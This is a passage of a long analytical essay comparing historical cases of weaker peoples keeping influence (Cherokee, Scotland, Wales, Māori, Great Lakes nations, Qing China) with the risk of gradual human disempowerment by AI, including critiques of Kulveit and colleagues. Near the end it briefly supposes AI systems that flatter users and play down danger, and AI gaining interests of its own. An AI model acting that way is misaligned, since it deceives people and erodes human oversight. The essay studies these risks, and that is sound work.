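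Tlaxcala's alliance with the Spanish may have earned it less than its petitions claimed. Arango-Puerta (2023), in *La ciudad de indios de Tehuacán*, names ten cities that had Indian governments under Spanish rule, including Texcoco and Tacuba, former partners in the Aztec empire. Tehuacán obtained this status only in 1660, when the king was selling city titles to pay for his wars. Spanish residents offered 1,000 pesos to make it a Spanish town, but they could not match the Indian nobles' offer of 1,000 pesos in cash and about 3,000 in credit. The nobles got privileges similar to Tlaxcala's, and in 1808 Spanish merchants and landowners were still asking the crown to abolish those privileges.

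The crown therefore had its own reasons for ruling through Indian councils, and Tlaxcala's military service probably won it better terms within a system that other cities shared. Tlaxcala's privileges outlasted Spain's need for allies against the Aztecs by nearly three centuries because the king's interests differed from those of the local Spaniards. The Cherokee, who had fought as allies under Jackson against a Creek faction in 1814, similarly hoped that the federal government would protect them from Georgia. But Jackson needed the support of southern voters, while a Spanish king did not depend on settlers' votes.

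### Would they have done better by staying apart?

Supporters of adopting the stronger side's ways can point to the extra decades it gave these peoples and to institutions that later generations revived. Critics can reply that it made these peoples easier to take over, because it created land that individuals could sell, records that outsiders could use, and leaders willing to deal. *Cherokee Census of 1835*, from In Time and Place, links that census to the Removal Act, which required the government to pay for farms, mills and houses. The Cherokee had built these partly to show that they belonged on their land, and officials counted them to estimate the cost of removal.

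The history of the Cherokee's neighbours gives little support to either view. Georgia forced out the Creeks in 1828, ten years before the Cherokee, but other Creeks remained in Alabama until 1836, so the Cherokee may have gained as little as two years. The Seminoles of Florida fought a long war, but the army still removed most of them. By 1850 the United States had removed 60,000 people from five southeastern nations. *Cherokee Removal* describes the deaths and suffering in the other removals, particularly the Creeks', as equally terrible. These comparisons can't isolate the effect of adoption, because all five nations had taken up American ways to some extent. They do suggest that settlers wanted the land enough to take it regardless of who held it.

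Tonga is a more useful comparison for Hawaii because it too was a Pacific kingdom with a single monarch and many chiefs. It adopted Christianity and, in 1875, a written constitution, but Banner notes that it prohibited land sales to foreigners throughout the nineteenth century. Tonga came under British protection in 1900 but kept its monarchy, and it regained full independence in 1970. The ban on sales was probably not the only reason the outcomes differed, since Hawaii's location attracted far more settlers. Banner thinks those settlers might have rebelled sooner if Hawaii's government had kept refusing to sell land, and he can't say whether the Māhele hastened or delayed annexation.

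Tonga borrowed a constitution without letting foreigners buy its land. Before 1850, Hawaii's government could also refuse all foreign buyers at once. Afterwards, each owner decided alone, and an owner in debt had good reason to sell even if Hawaiians as a whole would lose by it. Similarly, Māori tribes on New Zealand's North Island organised to refuse land sales for a decade or two, until the colonial government made it easier for dissenting individuals to sell. People might face the same problem if AI systems could own property. Even if each sale to an AI were voluntary and fairly priced, people as a group could end up with little left to bargain with.

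Adopting the stronger side's ways did leave the Cherokee with a constitution, a government and a court ruling that were still useful long after Georgia had won. But *Colonizing Hawaii and Colonizing Elsewhere* observes that historians of Indian law mainly treat the rulings of the 1830s as an anomaly in a longer story of shrinking Native autonomy. From the 1880s, the federal government broke up many of the reservations it had promised to Native nations. Later judges revived Marshall's reasoning, which strengthened Native governments where they then were, but the Cherokee did not get back their land in Georgia.

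## Guaranteed seats, laws and territory inside a larger state

The Cherokee won their case in the Supreme Court and still lost their land, because no one who could have enforced the ruling was accountable to them. Some weaker groups have joined a larger state on terms meant to prevent this. They share a government with the stronger side for most purposes, but keep their own courts, schools or territory, or a reserved block of seats in parliament.

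Seats and reserved powers protect a group differently. If only Scottish judges can settle a dispute over a Scottish will, it doesn't matter that England has ten times as many people. Seats only give the group votes in a body where the stronger side has more. In a parliament of 100, a group with ten seats can turn a 42–48 defeat into a 52–48 victory, but it can't change the result when the other members divide 30–60.

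Reserved powers are vulnerable because the stronger side can usually change the law that created them. They tend to last if abolishing them would be more trouble than it is worth. For example, the stronger side might have to find judges who know an unfamiliar legal system, or face riots or the anger of a foreign government.

### What Scotland kept in 1707

In 1707 the Scottish parliament agreed to merge with the English one. Scotland had about a million people, while England and Wales had more than five million. Scotland received 45 of the 558 seats in the House of Commons, or 8 per cent, and 16 seats in the House of Lords. It kept its private law, courts, Presbyterian church, universities and parish schools. England had good reasons to offer these terms, because it was at war with France and the Scottish parliament had threatened in 1704 to choose a different monarch from England's after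 Queen Anne's death.

Some guarantees were meant to be permanent. In the *Union with Scotland Act 1706*, the English parliament accepted Presbyterian church government as a "fundamental and essential Condition" of the union. The Law Society of Scotland's *The union and the law* counts the promise to keep the Court of Session, the highest civil court, in Scotland among the terms plainly intended to be perpetual. But under the text printed in *Anne*, a collection of statutes from the queen's reign, the British Parliament could regulate that court, and could change private law if this was for the "evident utility" of Scots. The treaty named nobody outside Parliament to judge whether a change met that test.

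Parliament soon tested the limits of the treaty. From 1708 the House of Lords, whose members were nearly all English, heard appeals from the Court of Session. In 1712 Parliament gave landowners back the right to choose parish ministers, over the church's protests. That quarrel split the church in 1843, when more than a third of its ministers left. In 1713 Scottish peers, angry about a malt tax, proposed ending the union and lost by only four votes. In 1747, after a rising in support of a rival royal family, Parliament abolished the private courts of Scottish landowners. The treaty had protected these courts as property, so Parliament compensated the owners.

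Scots also won a few disputes. In 1826 the government planned to ban banknotes worth less than £5 throughout Britain. Scots relied on £1 notes, and campaigners including the novelist Walter Scott persuaded the government to exempt Scotland. By then the original reasons for the treaty had largely gone, since nobody seriously disputed the succession and the last army to fight for the rival family had lost at Culloden in 1746.

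Scots law and the Scottish church outlasted those reasons by more than two centuries, and Scottish judges still make the final decision in most criminal cases. The institutions were evidently secure. Their survival is weaker evidence of influence, because Parliament seldom wanted to run Scotland's courts or schools itself and usually got its way when it badly wanted a change.

### Wales lost its law but regained a legislature

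England had conquered Wales by 1283, so the Welsh had much less to bargain with. Exploring Celtic Civilizations, a University of North Carolina teaching site, notes that the parliament that passed the first of the Acts of 1536–43 had no Welsh members. The Acts replaced what remained of Welsh law with English common law, so landowners' estates went to the eldest son instead of being divided. The courts had to use English, and Welsh speakers could hold public office only if they also used English.

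WJEC's *The Acts of Union 1536 and 1543*, a guide from an examination board, reports that 27 members from Wales took new seats in the Commons in 1542, most of them unopposed candidates selected by wealthy families. Wales also had its own courts, the Great Sessions, but they applied English law. According to the Open University's *Further developments*, an act of 1830 abolished them and created a single court system for England and Wales. English judges could take over this work easily because they already knew the law, whereas they would have had to learn another system to take over the work of Scotland's Court of Session.

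Seats alone gave Wales little protection when its interests clashed with England's. In 1957 Parliament allowed Liverpool to flood the Welsh-speaking village of Capel Celyn for a reservoir, even though no Welsh MP voted for the bill.

Forty years later, Scotland and Wales voted to have their own legislatures, with 74 per cent in favour in Scotland and 50.3 per cent in Wales. Both opened in 1999. The Scottish Parliament could pass its own laws on a wide range of subjects from the start, but the Welsh legislature could at first only fill in the details of laws made in London. It gained full law-making powers in its own fields in 2011.

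A people could therefore regain some self-government without having kept its own law, although keeping it seems to have helped. The British Parliament had been passing separate laws for Scotland since 1707, and a government department had run many Scottish affairs since 1885, so a Scottish parliament could take over existing lawmaking and administrative work. Wales had no such department until the 1960s.

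Neither country regained a legislature because of the treaty or the Acts themselves. Lecours, in *Nationalism and Dynamic Autonomy*, credits Scottish nationalism with pushing successfully for devolution, the transfer of powers from London. Being ruled by governments that most Scots had voted against helped the nationalist cause. In 1987 the Conservatives won only 10 of Scotland's 72 seats but governed with a large majority won mostly in England, and they introduced an unpopular local tax in Scotland a year before the rest of Britain.

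London can still overrule the Scottish and Welsh legislatures. In 2020 the British Parliament passed a law on trade within the United Kingdom even though both had refused consent. In 2022 the Supreme Court ruled that the Scottish Parliament could not hold a referendum on independence without London's agreement, and in 2023 the British government blocked a Scottish bill on changing legal gender. Scotland and Wales have real power over matters such as health and schools, but mostly when the British government doesn't object strongly.

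### The languages did not follow the institutions

Separate institutions do not protect everything about a people. Scotland kept more of them than Wales did, but its old language has fared worse. Scotland's 2022 census found about 69,700 people who could speak Gaelic, or 1.3 per cent of those aged three and over. The 2021 census in Wales found 538,300 Welsh speakers, or 17.8 per cent. Wales has less than three-fifths of Scotland's population but nearly eight times as many speakers of its old language.

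Nearly everyone in Wales spoke Welsh in 1536, while perhaps a quarter of Scots spoke Gaelic in the early eighteenth century. The judges, ministers and teachers who ran Scotland's institutions mostly came from the Lowlands and spoke Scots or English. Many saw Gaelic as a barrier to religion and good order, and church-backed schools in the Highlands tried to replace it with English. The treaty protected Scotland's institutions only from London, so it gave Gaelic speakers no protection from other Scots.

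Welsh was excluded from the courts but came to be used in church. In 1563 Parliament ordered a Welsh translation of the Bible, because it wanted the Welsh to become Protestants and most of them couldn't follow a service in English. The complete Bible appeared in 1588. Later, chapels and Sunday schools taught large numbers of people to read Welsh. The language survived partly because the stronger side found it useful for spreading Protestantism, so we can't infer from its survival whether the Welsh could have insisted on keeping it.

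### Four seats for Māori

Māori in New Zealand received guarantees before they became the weaker party. When Britain and Māori chiefs signed the Treaty of Waitangi in 1840, there were about 80,000 Māori and about 2,000 settlers. In the English text, the chiefs gave up sovereignty and kept possession of their lands. In the Māori text, which nearly all of them signed, they granted the British a right to govern but kept *tino rangatiratanga*, or full chiefly authority. The treaty created no court or council to settle what it meant.

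Settlers outnumbered Māori by the end of the 1850s. War broke out over land in 1860, and the government later confiscated more than a million hectares, some of which it returned. It had already bought most of the South Island. In 1877 New Zealand's chief justice dismissed the treaty as "a simple nullity". Māori owned about 80 per cent of the North Island in 1860 and about 40 per cent in 1890. Māori land is now about 5 per cent of the country.

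New Zealand's Parliament created four Māori seats in 1867, at first for only five years. Before then, most Māori men could not vote, because the franchise depended on individual property and Māori held land in common. With the new seats, all Māori men could vote, twelve years before all settler men could. But settlers had 72 seats, and Māori would have had about 15 in proportion to their population. Separate seats also suited settler politicians, because the arrangement kept Māori voters out of North Island districts where they might have decided the result.

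The seats did not stop the loss of land. Four members could not outvote 72, and Parliament passed one law after another that made Māori land easier to buy. Some Māori politicians gained influence as ministers. James Carroll slowed land sales in the early twentieth century while sitting for an ordinary district. Āpirana Ngata, who held a Māori seat, later won state money to develop Māori farms.

The four seats became more valuable when the other parties were evenly matched. In 1946 Labour won 42 seats and the National Party 38. All four Māori members belonged to Labour, so the government depended on them for its majority. The reforms of the period included more money for Māori welfare and housing. Even so, a threat by the Māori members to bring down the government would have been hard to believe, since National offered Māori less.

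### How the treaty came back into use

By the 1970s many Māori had moved to the cities, and a new generation was protesting about land. In 1975 thousands marched to Parliament. The same year, Parliament created the Waitangi Tribunal to investigate breaches of the treaty. Matiu Rata, the minister behind it, held one of the Māori seats. At first the Tribunal could consider only new grievances, but a 1985 law let it consider grievances dating back to 1840.

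The Tribunal can usually only make recommendations. Its findings carried more weight once Parliament began writing the treaty into ordinary laws. When the government tried to transfer large amounts of public land to state-owned companies, the New Zealand Māori Council sued under one of these laws. In 1987 the Court of Appeal ruled that the transfers could not go ahead without a system to protect Māori claims. This is a clear case of influence, because the government wanted to proceed but had to negotiate. Later settlements returned some land and paid several tribes compensation, although only for a small part of what they had lost.

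The number of Māori seats now depends on how many people register to vote in them, and there have been seven since 2002. The seats also became useful for bargaining between parties after New Zealand adopted proportional representation in 1996. The National Party promised to abolish them before the 2008 election, but it then needed support from the Māori Party, which held five of them, and dropped the plan.

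Much of the protection Māori have still depends on who governs, as the record of the coalition that took office in 2023 shows. In April 2025 Parliament rejected, by 112 votes to 11, a bill from the small ACT party that would have given the treaty's principles a new and narrower legal meaning. More than 40,000 people had marched against it. The vote doesn't prove that Māori could block what the government wanted, because National, the largest party in the coalition, had never promised to pass the bill. Later that year the coalition made it harder for Māori to win customary title to the coast and ended school boards' legal duty to give effect to the treaty. It also ordered a review of the Tribunal. ACT wants to abolish the Māori seats and New Zealand First has called for a referendum on them, a debate that continued into 2026. Parliament could abolish the seats by a simple majority, although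 it needs three-quarters of its members or a referendum to change several other parts of electoral law.

For much of their first century, the Māori seats had little effect on what the government did. But they kept Māori politicians in Parliament, where they could act when protest, close elections and a new voting system gave them the chance. This was worth having, but it was less than preserved influence, because that chance depended on conditions nobody foresaw in 1867.

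### How often groups lose self-rule, and what happens next

*Survival of the Fittest* (Anderson and Costa, 2016) reports that, among the self-governing regions states have created for ethnic groups since 1945, more have lasted than failed. But a state can keep a region's autonomy on paper while taking it away in practice. *Lost Autonomy, Nationalism and Separatism* (Siroky and Cuffe) counts Tibet as having lost its autonomy in 1949, although China still officially calls it an autonomous region.

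Siroky and Cuffe compared 324 ethnic groups in about 100 countries at five-year intervals from 1960 to 2000. Earlier researchers had often combined groups that had never had autonomy with groups that had lost it. When Siroky and Cuffe separated them, the groups that had lost autonomy were the most likely to have a sustained separatist movement. Their odds of having one were six to nine times those of groups that still had autonomy, after allowing for differences such as wealth, oil and type of government.

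Losing autonomy seems to give a group a grievance without immediately taking away its leaders and organisations, and to make the state's next promise harder to believe. Yugoslavia gave Kosovo, a mostly Albanian province, wide autonomy in 1974 and revoked it around 1990. Many of the people and organisations from the autonomous period then supported a peaceful movement for self-rule, and later an armed one. South Sudan followed a similar course after Sudan's government ended its autonomy in 1983.

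*Political Exclusion, Lost Autonomy, and Escalating Conflict over Self-Determination* (Germann and Sambanis, 2020) follows more than 750 groups between 1946 and 2012. For each year, it records whether a group began making peaceful claims for self-rule and whether existing peaceful claims turned violent. The table compares years soon after a loss of autonomy with other years.

| Outcome in a given year | No loss in the previous two years | Loss in the previous two years |
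|---|---|---|
| New peaceful claims | 0.76% (179 of 23,516) | 7.6% (13 of 171) |
| Peaceful claims turn violent | 2.2% (145 of 6,616) | 20.3% (14 of 69) |
| Peaceful claims turn violent for the first time | 1.5% (71 of 4,728) | 14.0% (6 of 43) |

The differences are large but rest on few cases. When Germann and Sambanis allowed for other differences between groups, the estimated risk of violence after a recent loss of autonomy fell from 20 to about 12 per cent, compared with 2 per cent without one. The result for first-time violence was less certain. They do not claim that losing autonomy causes violence, since a government may revoke autonomy because it expects a rebellion.

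In their data, groups that had lost self-rule at some time since 1800 account for 47 per cent of the yearly observations without an existing claim and 73 per cent of those with a peaceful one. These percentages do not measure how often states revoke autonomy, since a loss can also mean that a foreign power annexed a country or that a new border cut a group off from its homeland. They also leave out gradual erosion. Germann and Sambanis explain in their appendix that they counted only major losses, so the Soviet Union's demotion of Abkhazia to a lower form of autonomy in 1931 does not appear.

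The risk of rebellion gives a state some reason to leave a region's autonomy in place, but not a strong one. In about four out of five cases in the table, the claims stayed peaceful that year even after a recent loss of autonomy. Fighting can also make the loss permanent. *Politics after Autonomy*, a 2023 dissertation on all the world's autonomous regions between 1989 and 2019, finds that armed conflict gives governments a pretext for taking back more power. People facing more capable AI systems might lack even this weak deterrent, unless they could still disrupt something the systems needed.

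### What the lasting arrangements had in common

The Åland Islands, a Swedish-speaking part of Finland with about 30,000 people, have unusually strong protections. The islanders wanted to join Sweden, but in 1921 the League of Nations left the islands with Finland on condition that Finland protect their language and local ownership of land. Outsiders still face restrictions on buying land, and Finland's parliament cannot change the law on autonomy without the consent of the islands' own parliament. The autonomy has outlasted the League, which dissolved in 1946. By then the islanders had their own institutions, and Finland was used to dealing with them.

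An outside guarantor mattered more in South Tyrol, a mostly German-speaking province that Italy took from Austria after the First World War. In 1946 Italy promised Austria that the province would have autonomy, then joined it to a larger region with an Italian majority. Austria took the dispute to the United Nations in 1960, and in 1972 Italy transferred most of the region's powers to the province itself. Schulte, in *Peace through Self-Determination*, counts both Åland and South Tyrol as successes. He argues that autonomy lasts when the majority and the minority come to recognise each other as members of the same political community, and that outside pressure can encourage this recognition but not create it.

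Schulte counts Jammu and Kashmir, in India, as a failure. Under the Indian constitution, the central government needed the consent of an assembly in Kashmir to end the region's special status. In 2019 Kashmir was under direct central rule and had no sitting assembly, so India's parliament gave the consent on its behalf. The Supreme Court upheld the end of the special status in 2023. A veto gives little protection if the stronger side can suspend the body that holds it and then act in its place.

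Anderson and Costa found that arrangements giving either the central government or the region too much power were less likely to last than balanced ones. Adjustable terms may also help. Lecours argues in *Secessionism and Autonomy* that people have less reason to support secession when their autonomy can adapt to a changing national identity than when it stays fixed.

None of these studies isolates the effect of separate courts, schools, land or a veto, but the individual cases suggest that the weaker side must be able to staff and run whatever it keeps. This would be difficult for people who wanted to keep certain decisions for themselves rather than leave them to AI. A country might require human judges in every court, but if those judges relied on AI to find the law, assess the evidence and draft their rulings, they would have formal authority over courts they could no longer run without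 it.

### Do guarantees only reflect the strength of those who win them?

Scotland entered the union as an independent kingdom and Wales as a conquered country. Scotland's better terms may therefore have lasted because Scots were stronger, and the treaty may have added little. The comparison across countries has the same problem, since a group strong enough to win autonomy may also be strong enough to defend it.

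Strength only partly explains who gets autonomy. Ackrén (2009), in *Conditions for Different Autonomy Regimes in the World*, identifies two routes to it. Some territories are distant and have a history of strategic importance, and others have small, ethnically distinct populations. Both routes require democracy. A state may give up little by granting autonomy to a small group, which would help explain Åland. If so, the group's safety would depend on the arrangement continuing to demand little of the state.

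Comparing each group with itself over time reduces this problem. *Restrictions of Ethnic Group Rights and the Violent Escalation of Self-Determination Conflicts* does this for every self-determination dispute between 1945 and 2020. It compares how the risk of violence changed after a state restricted a group's rights with how it changed for other groups over the same period. This removes the effect of lasting differences between groups, such as size or location. The risk rose after restrictions, by about as much when states restricted other ethnic rights as when they made major cuts to autonomy. Guarantees therefore seem to affect whether groups fight, whatever the groups' strength. The study doesn't measure whether peaceful groups with guarantees get what they want more often.

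A better test of influence is whether a guarantee lasts when the group behind it becomes weaker. Scotland's guarantees partly pass this test. Its courts and church remained after Culloden, when there was no realistic prospect of a Scottish army threatening London. The Treaty of Waitangi mostly fails. Māori fell to about 6 per cent of New Zealand's population by the end of the nineteenth century, and governments ignored the treaty. They began to honour it only as Māori numbers and political organisation recovered. In the 2023 census, Māori were 17.8 per cent of the population.

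Australia gives some idea of what might have happened without the treaty or the seats. Britain colonised it too, but made no treaty with Aboriginal peoples that later governments recognised, and Parliament has never reserved seats for them. The High Court did not recognise their traditional title to land until 1992. In 2023, 60 per cent of voters rejected a proposal to give them an advisory body in the constitution. Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people are less than 4 per cent of Australia's population, which probably explains much of the difference. But when Māori regained some political strength, they already had a signed treaty to take to court and members in Parliament who could help make it enforceable.

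## Influence that lasts while the stronger side needs the weaker

The four Māori members of New Zealand's Parliament were in their best position in 1946, when Labour needed them for its majority. Many weaker groups have had this kind of influence. The stronger side needs them to work, fight, pay taxes or help it govern, so it has to offer something in return until it finds a substitute.

### Being needed and being able to refuse

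A group can demand at most what the other side would lose if the group refused to cooperate. Suppose the kingdom in the harbour story earns 100 gold pieces a year from ships that the fishers pilot, and would earn 30 if it had to rely on its own poor charts. A refusal would cost the kingdom 70, so the fishers can ask for up to 70 in money or concessions. If better charts let the kingdom earn 95 without the fishers, they can ask for no more than 5. The kingdom may still employ every pilot, so a group can lose most of its influence while its members keep their jobs.

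The group must also be able to refuse. Plague killed between a third and a half of England's people in 1348 and 1349. Parliament tried to hold wages at their old level, but landowners were so short of workers that wages rose over the following decades. Labour was also scarce in much of eastern Europe, but landlords there eventually tied peasants to their estates. Planters in the American South depended heavily on enslaved workers and used force to avoid bargaining with them.

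### The Great Lakes between empires

*The Middle Ground* (White 1991) describes a region where Native peoples kept this kind of influence for a century and a half. In the mid-seventeenth century, Iroquois attacks drove many Algonquian-speaking peoples west to the upper Great Lakes. French traders followed them for beaver furs. France also needed warriors, because by the 1750s it had only about 60,000 settlers in Canada, while Britain's mainland colonies had more than a million. From the French, the Algonquians wanted guns, cloth and metal tools, as well as help settling quarrels among refugees from many peoples.

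The French governor became the Algonquians' "father". The French expected children to obey their father, but Algonquian fathers gave presents and did not give orders. The alliance worked largely on Algonquian terms, and officials in France resented paying for the yearly gifts. White calls this kind of arrangement a middle ground. Each side justified its demands by appealing to what it thought were the other's customs. Both sides were often wrong about these, and new customs grew out of the mistakes. White says a middle ground required that "whites could neither dictate to Indians nor ignore them" (quoted in *What Is the Middle Ground, Anyway?*, Deloria 2006).

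A dispute at Detroit in 1706 shows how this worked. Ottawa fighters attacked some Miami, who were also French allies, and a French priest and a soldier died in the fighting. The governor demanded the head of Le Pesant, the Ottawa leader he blamed. By Ottawa custom, the killers' side could make amends with gifts or captives, and no Ottawa chief had the power to hand over a man of Le Pesant's standing for execution. After a year of argument, the Ottawa delivered him to the French fort, where he asked for mercy. The French got a public submission, but Le Pesant soon escaped and was not executed.

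Britain conquered Canada in 1760, so the Algonquians could no longer play one empire against another. The British commander, Jeffrey Amherst, cut the gifts and restricted sales of gunpowder. In 1763 an alliance that included the Ottawa leader Pontiac captured eight British forts. Britain recalled Amherst, brought back the gifts and banned settlement west of the Appalachians, although it could not enforce the ban. The Algonquians had lost much of their value as allies, but they could still do Britain serious harm if it ignored them.

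American independence let the Native peoples south of the Great Lakes bargain between rival powers again, since Britain wanted a barrier between Canada and the United States. A Native confederacy killed more than 600 American soldiers in a single battle in 1791. But when American troops defeated it in 1794, the British garrison nearby shut its gates on the retreating warriors. In the peace talks of 1814, Britain demanded a separate Native territory south of the lakes, then gave up the demand. Britain never again needed the confederacy enough to fight for it. Beaver had become scarce, and American settlers wanted farmland, which Native people could provide only by leaving. Ohio had about 45,000 settlers in 1800 and 581,000 in 1820. Over the next three decades, the United States removed most of the Native peoples south of the lakes.

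The arrangement only delayed the loss, though by about six generations. The customs themselves gave little protection. In the preface to the book's 2011 edition, White notes that the French took the same gifts and ceremonies west of the Missouri River, where nothing as durable developed. He thinks a lasting middle ground requires both mutual need and a rough balance of power, with neither side strong enough to compel the other. Deloria concludes that this severely limits where else the idea applies. It would apply to people and AI only while each needed the other and neither could overpower the other.

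### The Manchus and their Chinese officials

In China, the conquerors were badly outnumbered. The Manchus, who came from beyond the Great Wall in the north-east, took Beijing in 1644 and ruled China as the Qing dynasty until 1912. A few hundred thousand Manchus governed well over 100 million Chinese, and they could not have collected taxes or judged lawsuits in more than a thousand counties by themselves. They restarted the examinations for Chinese officials within two years, and soon gave each of the six central ministries one Manchu head and one Chinese head.

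The Chinese got some of what they wanted because the Manchus needed them. In 1645 the dynasty ordered Chinese men to shave the front of their heads and braid the rest, as Manchu men did. Many refused, and soldiers killed tens of thousands of people in the towns that resisted. Chinese men wore the braid until the dynasty fell. The Manchus also disliked the Chinese custom of binding girls' feet and tried to ban it, but gave up in 1668. They were willing to kill to enforce the braid because it was a visible sign of loyalty. They were not willing to do the same over foot-binding, which officials would have had to police inside millions of homes.

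Historians disagree about who changed whom. Ping-ti Ho argued in 1967 that the Qing succeeded because the Manchus adopted Chinese government and Confucian learning early and thoroughly. Evelyn Rawski argued nearly the opposite in her 1996 presidential address to the Association for Asian Studies. She held that the Manchus succeeded because they stayed distinct, and because their ties to Mongols and other Inner Asian peoples let them rule those peoples differently from how they ruled the Chinese. Historians had begun to read the dynasty's Manchu-language records and found that its rulers had kept their own rituals and their own military organisation, the banners. Ho replied in 1998 that this was a false choice, since the Manchus could build an Inner Asian empire and still become Chinese in most of the ways that mattered for governing China.

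If Ho is right, the conquered Chinese had a great deal of influence, because emperors came to judge themselves by standards that Chinese scholars had written and knew how to interpret. An official could therefore oppose an emperor's wishes by quoting the emperor's own principles. In Rawski's account, the Chinese had influence mainly where the dynasty needed them. They helped to run the Chinese provinces, but the office that dealt with Mongolia and Tibet employed almost no one except Manchus and Mongols.

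Neither account settles the matter, because a ruler who writes Chinese poetry can still ignore Chinese advice. The dynasty's crises are better evidence. The banner armies failed against the Taiping rebels in the 1850s, so the court let Chinese officials raise their own armies and taxes, and Chinese governors ran most provinces afterwards. In May 1911 the court appointed a cabinet of thirteen with only four Chinese members. A revolt began that October, and most of the southern provinces broke away. The court turned to Yuan Shikai, a Chinese general it had dismissed, and he negotiated the dynasty's abdication. The Manchus had never found a substitute for Chinese officials and soldiers, so Chinese influence grew for as long as the dynasty lasted.

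People could end up in a position like the Manchus', with AI in the role of the people they ruled. People would hold the offices and the legal authority, but AI systems would do most of the skilled work, and people could no longer manage without them. On Ho's account, such rulers gradually take on the outlook of those who do the work. Rawski's account is more encouraging, because it suggests that a small ruling group can stay in charge for centuries if it keeps its own institutions and army. But the Manchus staffed their institutions and army themselves, at least until the 1850s.

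### Why institutions serve people, and how AI could change that

Kulveit and colleagues apply the idea of dependence to all of humanity. Their first premise is that economies, states and cultures broadly give people what they want, but that nothing guarantees this. Their second is that people keep these systems serving them partly through deliberate acts, such as voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and partly by being indispensable, because no economy or government has ever run without human work and thought. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that we underrate the effect of being indispensable because nobody has seen a society that didn't need people.

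Companies make what people want because people have money to spend, and most people have money because someone needs their work. Consumer spending is about 70 per cent of the American economy. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, which is partly why they built schools and extended the vote. Even a dictator needs police, who might refuse an order. Culture has had a cruder safeguard, since an ideology that ruins the community that holds it tends to disappear with that community.

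The third premise is that AI could do this work instead, which would weaken deliberate action too. A strike achieves little if the employer can replace every striker. A government that lives on taxes from AI companies loses little revenue by neglecting the unemployed, and AI-run police would not hesitate to break up their protests. This premise demands the most of AI. When earlier machines took over particular tasks, people moved on to others, so the argument requires AI that can replace people at nearly everything. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, notes that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. The argument does depend on this, but progress has shown no sign of stopping since Kulveit and colleagues published in January 2025.

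Nobody has to plan this. Companies that insist on human decisions lose business to companies that don't, and armies face the same pressure. Students stop training for work they expect AI to take over, which speeds up the replacement.

The fourth premise is that institutions already reward some things that hurt people. Tobacco companies spent decades shaping the law and public opinion to protect their sales. AI systems working for such a company would presumably do this better.

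The fifth is that losses in one system weaken people's defences in the others. Suppose AI takes most jobs and the government supports everyone by taxing AI profits. This protects people's incomes, but they now depend on a government that no longer depends on their taxes, so they lose some of their influence over it. Something like this happened to the Native peoples of the Great Lakes and the Ohio valley. In 1803 President Thomas Jefferson advised the governor of the Indiana Territory to let influential Native people run up debts at government trading posts, because they would then be willing to pay with land.

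Kulveit and colleagues conclude that people could permanently lose the ability to direct their future and, in the extreme case, become unable to afford land, energy or food. Their premises support the first conclusion much better than the second, because people who own property and have legal protection can still afford food long after anyone needs their work. The milder outcome resembles one the paper describes among Indigenous peoples in North America today. Their artists make more elaborate traditional work than before and digital media spread their cultural knowledge more widely, but their cultures remain marginal in the states that govern them.

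### The proposed remedies

As a first remedy, Kulveit and colleagues would track AI's share of the economy, counted separately from labour and capital, and how many major corporate decisions AI makes. They would also monitor whether laws are becoming too complex for people to follow. Second, they would limit AI's role directly by requiring human oversight of critical decisions, restricting what AI can own and taxing AI revenue progressively. They expect these limits to work mostly as stopgaps, since companies will try harder to get round a limit the more it costs them. A country that kept strict limits might also fall behind those that did not.

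They also want to give people better tools, such as faster and more representative democratic procedures and AI delegates that argue for a person's interests as fast as other AI systems operate. Finally, they call for research into how a whole society of people and AI systems could keep serving people, and they admit that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for this.

All of these remedies require people to use influence they still have. *Position* (2026) proposes a tax on the tokens (small units of text) that AI models process, and urges governments to pass it before they lose their incentive to look after citizens.

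### Would owners and voters keep control?

People own the companies that own the AI. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a detailed critique, argues that if AI systems earn no wages, all the income from their work goes to human owners, who can have AI invest it for them. If AI systems do earn wages, competition among easily copied workers might push those wages down to the cost of running the computers, and governments could tax the rest. The critique accepts that most people could lose their influence, but expects power to end up with a small number of owners, executives and officials. It sees no good reason why those few would lose power too, provided AI systems do what they are told. Its author guesses that everyone losing power while AI is technically under control is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a disaster caused by AI with the wrong goals.

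David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, answered this kind of objection in an interview with Wiblin by pointing to English history. Aristocrats owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, yet mostly missed out on the new wealth. Kings once had absolute power and became figureheads.

The aristocrats are a good warning for anyone whose wealth is in houses or ordinary savings, but a weaker one for the owners of AI companies, who are in the position of the factory owners. The kings fit better, though force played a large part in their decline. Parliament's army defeated Charles I and Parliament had him executed, and James II fled an invasion that leading politicians had invited. But kings were vulnerable because they needed Parliament to raise money for their wars. Like the Manchus, they had formal power but depended on others to use it.

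The disagreement is largely about whether AI would have interests of its own, as Parliament did. An AI that only carries out its owner's wishes is no rival, however much the owner depends on it. Defenders of Kulveit's argument can reply that a government's AI systems would probably serve the government as an institution rather than any particular minister, as civil servants do. Ministers might then keep signing decisions they could neither check nor change. This seems plausible for a large bureaucracy, but less so for a company with one dominant owner.

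Voting is the other safeguard. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which defends a type of corporation designed for AI agents, answers the worry about disempowerment by pointing out that people will still vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. It adds that taxes might discourage work less among AIs than among people, since AI may have no use for leisure. Voters have influence now. Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026) reports that the American midterm elections of November 2026 swung partly on a backlash against the rapid expansion of AI. But those voters still did most of the country's work, so the result doesn't show how much influence their votes would have if nobody needed their work.

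Oil states are the closest test, because their governments are funded by oil and so need much less from their citizens. *Position* counts Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman among them and claims that most of their citizens live in abject poverty. In fact, most Saudis and Omanis live fairly well but have little say in government, so their countries are better examples of disempowerment than of hardship. Norway found oil in 1969 and stayed a democracy. In a 2011 study, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over many decades and found that relying more on oil and minerals did not generally make them less democratic. Perhaps oil helps autocrats stay in power but does not bring down established democracies. That would favour people who already have strong institutions when AI arrives.

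Pensioners are another encouraging case. Few employers or armies need them, yet governments are afraid to cut their pensions because pensioners vote in large numbers. They also have working children, and most workers expect to be pensioners one day. No democracy has yet had an electorate in which most people were supported as pensioners are and nobody worked.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also argues that a slow process gives people time to respond, with powerful AI to help them. This is a good reason to expect people to notice the problem, but it is less clear that they would act in time, because each step may benefit the people who take it. In one scenario the critique describes, people come to prefer AI systems that flatter them and play down the danger, while those who insist on truthful AI use it less and own a shrinking part of the economy. Its author found this scenario more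 convincing than expected.

### Labour's share of income in 2026

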